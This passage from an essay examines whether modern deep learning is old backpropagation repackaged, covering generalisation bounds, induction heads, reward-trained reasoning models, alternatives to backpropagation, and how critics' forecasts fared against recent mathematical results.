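Wilson thinks that the whole puzzle is older and less mysterious than most researchers believe. A polynomial with powers up to 150 can fit pure noise, but if the training penalises high powers more than low ones, it still draws a sensible curve through sensible data. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, reproduces what Zhang and colleagues saw when they randomised only some of the labels. Wilson also argues that a long-established kind of guarantee covers these cases. With probability 1 − δ,

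error on new cases ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of examples and K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained network. The number of parameters doesn't appear. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has an error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't compress below about 166,000 bits, and the formula then allows an error above 100%, which is no guarantee at all. So the formula separates the two cases that the older measures of capacity couldn't.

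Researchers still disagree about why networks end up with compressible solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient descent favours them, as it does in the example with two weights. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data, and it generalised about as well as a trained one. That would mean that good solutions outnumber bad ones. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimate that we understand about 95% of double descent, but say that the more general question of when fitting noise does harm is unsolved.

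The results for the network with one hidden layer matter most to the repackaging argument. It memorised almost all the random labels, and with real labels it still did five times as well as guessing. Apart from its ReLUs and its size, it is the kind of network people trained in the 1980s. It seems that the old networks could also have generalised despite an enormous capacity to memorise, if anyone had been able to train large enough ones.

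### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning has a better claim to be new. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3, a Transformer with 175 billion parameters trained only to predict the next token. When the prompt contained some worked sums followed by an unfinished one, GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right and 80% of the three-digit ones. A 13-billion-parameter version got only about half of the two-digit sums right. GPT-3 used the examples without changing its weights, whereas the 1989 addition network had to change its weights to learn new sums and lost its ability to do the old ones.

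Researchers understand part of how this works. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", attention units that continue a pattern by copying the token that followed the current one last time. Suppose the text so far is "blue cat red dog blue". In an early layer, one attention unit adds to each token's signal a record of the token before it, so the signal at "cat" includes "comes after blue". In a later layer, an induction head at the final "blue" produces a query for whatever comes after "blue". Only the key at "cat" matches, so the head copies "cat" into the prediction. If the match scores 5 and the other four tokens score 0, the softmax gives "cat" e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97% of the attention weight.

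This takes two layers of attention, because the second step uses the result of the first. Olsson and colleagues found that Transformers with one layer didn't develop induction heads. In deeper ones, the heads appeared quite suddenly early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers changed the design so that each key could include the previous token, one layer was enough. Removing the heads from small models eliminated most of their in-context learning, but for large models the researchers showed only that the heads appeared at the same time as the improvement.

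Copying can't explain how a model translates a new word from a few examples, because the answer isn't in the examples. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2025 that the attention units that matter most for learning from examples carry a compact summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". Many of these units had been induction heads earlier in training.

In some cases a network may be running gradient descent inside the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, and a unit without a curve starts with all its weights w at zero. The half-squared error is ½ Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)², so one step of gradient descent gives

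w = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ

and the unit's answer for a new input x is

w·x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

This is attention without the softmax, with the example inputs as keys, their answers as values and the new input as the query. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues pointed this out in 2023, and found that small Transformers trained on such problems learned to do almost exactly the same calculation. It is less clear whether large language models do anything similar with ordinary text. If they do, part of what looks new about them is a very old procedure that they learned in training.

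The idea of learning with fixed weights goes back at least to 1990, when Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell argued that a recurrent network could do it. In 2001 Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Conwell trained an LSTM on many different quadratic functions and froze its weights, after which it could learn new functions from examples, but only quadratics. Wilson adds that a Gaussian process also adapts to new data without changing its underlying model, but he calls the breadth of in-context learning in Transformers unprecedented. For instance, a language model trained on text can forecast series of numbers about as well as some models built for forecasting.

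### A language network from 1987

Hanson regards GPT-3 as a continuation of his own work. He told Hinton in 2022 that it was "very much what we were trying to do in the 80s". He had in mind PARSNIP, a network that Hanson and Kegl (1987) trained by backpropagation on real sentences. Like a language model, it took its targets from the text itself. It had to reproduce each sentence after compressing it into 45 hidden units, so it couldn't just copy the words from input to output.

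PARSNIP's input was grammatical categories, such as "article" or "noun", which linguists had assigned by hand, rather than the words themselves. After 180 passes through 1,000 sentences of up to 15 words, it could reproduce about 85% of the categories. On 1,000 new sentences it scored 84%. About 50 points of that came just from where words and sentences ended, but the rest shows real generalisation.

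It could also fill gaps. For example, given an article, a noun, a blank, an article and a noun, it put a verb in the blank. It accepted the pattern of "The rat the cat chased died", although its training data contained no sentence like that. It failed on "The rat the cat the dog bit chased died", which people also find very hard.

PARSNIP was trained on text without separate answers, so the idea was not new in 2020. Shalizi goes further in *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc*, saying he can't see how such "self-supervised" learning differs from what statisticians have done with series of numbers since about 1900. But PARSNIP had 24,615 parameters, and GPT-3 had about seven million times as many. PARSNIP also learned one task, and no input could make it add or translate.

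### Learning to reason from rewards

In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it had trained a model called R1-Zero to reason. It gave a pretrained language model problems whose answers a program could check. The model got a reward for a correct answer and for setting out its work in the required format. DeepSeek gave it no examples of good reasoning to imitate.

For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, and each attempt gets a score that compares its reward r with the rest of the group:

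A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose one attempt out of four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Backpropagation supplies the slopes used to make every token in the correct attempt more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these scores. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The problems therefore have to be hard enough that the model fails sometimes but not always.

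The reward depends only on the result, but some ways of writing an answer lead to correct results more often, and training reinforces those. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. They began to include checks of earlier steps and new attempts after apparent mistakes. On a 2024 American mathematics contest, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

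Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is new. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that, given hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original pretrained models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with rewards. This suggests that the training made models use good reasoning more often but didn't teach them any new reasoning. Later that year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with rewards for much longer, and it solved some kinds of problem that the original model failed however many times it tried. Both results can be right if short training mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more often and long training adds to them.

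The closest precursor is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. A network with one hidden layer estimated the chance of winning from each position. After every move, backpropagation adjusted the network's previous estimate towards the new one, or towards the actual result if the game had ended. A version with 80 hidden units played 1.5 million games against itself. It then lost a 40-game series against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

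By 1992, a network called TD-Gammon had already learned to play backgammon at an expert level by backpropagation, using only wins and losses. Backgammon made this easier because even two players who choose their moves at random will eventually finish a game, and one of them will win. A network that writes random text will never produce a correct proof, so reasoning models need pretraining first.

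### The plateau and the replacement

In MIT Technology Review in 2017, James Somers raised the possibility that deep learning would plateau but didn't predict it. He advised readers who wanted to find the next big thing to look at ideas that didn't work yet. One such idea came from Eyal Dechter, a cognitive scientist who wanted programs to build up a library of reusable skills and apply them to new tasks. Somers wrote that Dechter's two-year-old daughter could recognise a hot dog after seeing one, whereas a deep learning system might need 40 million pictures. Dechter thought computers were nowhere near replacing lawyers.

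The gap was real, but the first big improvement came from backpropagation, the method that Somers thought might be nearly exhausted. Google researchers had published the Transformer three months before his article appeared. Within three years, GPT-3, a Transformer trained by backpropagation, could pick up some tasks from a handful of examples.

Hinton's forecast was bolder than Somers's. According to Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017), he said at a conference that year that major progress would probably require inventing entirely new methods. He told Axios that learning without labels probably meant getting rid of backpropagation. Other scientists at the conference thought backpropagation would keep a central role, and so far they have been right. The first GPT model, released the following year, used backpropagation to learn from unlabelled text.

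Hinton did work on alternatives. When Somers met him, he was trying to build networks from "capsules", small groups of units that describe an object. The length of a capsule's output gives the probability that the object is present, and the direction describes its position, size and tilt. Each capsule predicts the outputs of the capsules above it, and sends its signal mainly to those where many predictions agree. Capsules hadn't improved his results much, but he was sure that "this thing just has to be right". A few weeks later he and his colleagues Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst reported a version that misclassified only 0.25% of the MNIST digits. On the photographs of CIFAR-10 it did no better than early convolutional networks had, and capsules never became widely used. Hinton and his colleagues trained them with backpropagation, so capsules wouldn't have replaced it anyway.

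Other researchers tried to change the backward pass. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent the error signals back through fixed random weights, which avoids the weight transport that Grossberg objects to. Small networks still learned, because their forward weights gradually came to match the random ones. But when Sergey Bartunov and others, including Lillicrap and Hinton, tried this and similar methods on ImageNet in 2018, the methods did much worse than backpropagation.

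At the end of the 2022 conversation, Hanson said a young postdoc might be about to discover a new learning algorithm. Hinton replied that the discoverer could just as well be an elderly researcher hoping to "get lucky one more time". That December, Hinton published the forward-forward algorithm, which has no backward pass. Each layer adds up the squares of its units' outputs and adjusts its own weights to make the total high for real data and low for false data, such as a picture of a 3 with the label 7. On MNIST its error rate was 1.36%, about the same as ordinary backpropagation, but it needed about three times as many passes through the data. Hinton concluded that it was unlikely to replace backpropagation except where saving electricity matters a great deal.

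In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters without computing any slopes. They made small random changes to all the weights at once, tested the results, and shifted the weights in the directions that worked best. This takes much less computation than changing one weight at a time, and it worked well on some reasoning problems. But the models had already been pretrained with backpropagation.

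### Questions with "not" in them

Michael Jordan's best-known example of what computers couldn't do came in 2014, when he told Gomes that Google's search engine handled the word "not" badly, as in a request for a city that is not near a river. This was an accurate description of the search engines of the time, not a forecast. Language models now answer such questions routinely, but some related systems still have trouble. In tests by Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues in 2025, networks that match pictures with descriptions often did no better than chance on descriptions of what a picture did not contain.

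Jordan predicted a "big-data winter". He expected people to say within two to five years, or by 2019, that big data had come and gone, because companies had promised too much without doing careful statistics. Instead, companies trained models on ever larger collections of text. He also expected question answering to improve first in one narrow subject, such as geography, and then to widen, as speech recognition had done, but it improved mainly through training on every subject at once. His complaint that machine learning systems didn't report their uncertainty has held up better, since leading models still guess on many questions they can't answer.

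In the conversation with Hanson, Hinton defended a language test that Hector Levesque and other researchers in symbolic AI had proposed. In "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. A translator has to know which, because the two nouns have different genders in French. Hinton said that once networks could solve such problems, it would be hard to deny that they understood. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that in 2019 some had already scored above 90% on a standard set. Gary Marcus and his co-authors on that paper didn't accept that the networks had acquired common sense.

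### The wall

Marcus made his best-known forecast in March 2022, in the Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He wrote that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. He argued that models larger than GPT-3 were more fluent, but that their gains in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense had started to falter. He doubted that predicting words better would ever amount to understanding. In one of his examples, someone pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continues the story by having the person drink it and die.

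He was wrong about how reasoning would progress. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and training with rewards brought much larger gains after that. He has a better case if the wall means that making models bigger stops helping on its own. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and late 2025, although it has fallen quickly since.

Marcus's warning about unreliable answers has held up, because models still make up facts fluently. He also recommended hybrids that combine networks with symbols, and counted DeepMind's AlphaGo among their successes because it combined a network with a search through possible moves. Today's systems partly fit that advice, since language models now write and run ordinary computer programs, but the model usually writes the program itself, whereas Marcus expected researchers to build the symbols in.

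Marcus's essay begins with a failed forecast by Hinton, a supporter of deep learning. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus noted that six years later it had not replaced any radiologists.

### From under 5% to full marks

In *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence* (2025), Grossberg argues that large language models "literally do not know what they are talking about". He supports this with a test in which Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The problems require complete proofs, and expert graders gave the models an average score below 5%.

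The evidence was out of date before his article appeared on 30 July 2025. Petrov and colleagues had already added a result of about 25% for a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Earlier that month, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced that their systems had scored 35 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores for their systems. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to NDTV.

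Contest problems have known solutions, and a model may have trained on similar ones. Open problems are a harder test because the model can't have memorised a solution. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in a single year was four.

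Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures don't support the suspicion that AI mostly searches quickly for counterexamples, which would take less insight than finding proofs.

Grossberg cited a score under 5% on the olympiad as evidence that these models lack intelligence, so full marks a year later must count against that view. This result doesn't answer his other charges, since a network can prove theorems and still forget what it learned or be hard to explain.

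### What a new ability proves

Networks that solve open problems could still be using the method of 1986, because a large difference in ability can come from a difference in size, data or starting point, with the learning procedure unchanged. The two versions of GPT-3 had the same design and the same kind of training, but only the larger one could reliably add two-digit numbers. TD-Gammon and DeepSeek's model both learned by backpropagation, the first from its own wins and losses and the second from its own right and wrong answers.

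Somers and Grossberg both make the opposite inference, from the method to its limits, which is just as weak. One-layer and two-layer Transformers learn by the same procedure, but only the two-layer ones developed induction heads, which continue a pattern from the prompt. Someone who studied only the one-layer models could have wrongly concluded that backpropagation can't teach a network to do this.

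To show that an old method has kept an old limit, a critic has to trace the limit to the method itself, which is sometimes possible. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah studied a puzzle in which a network is given a row of binary digits and has to determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, without being told which positions count. For any two different choices of positions, the right answers agree on exactly half of all possible rows, so a nearly correct choice looks no better than any other wrong one. The gradient is almost the same whichever positions count, so it can't guide training toward them. In their experiments, networks learned the puzzle when the rows were short, but with around 30 digits they did no better than guessing.

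A bigger network doesn't solve this, because the problem lies in the slopes, but different training can. In 2024 Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a one-layer Transformer can learn the puzzle very quickly by gradient descent if its training includes the intermediate results. It then learns to combine two digits at a time and write down the running answer, and the gradient for each step points the right way.
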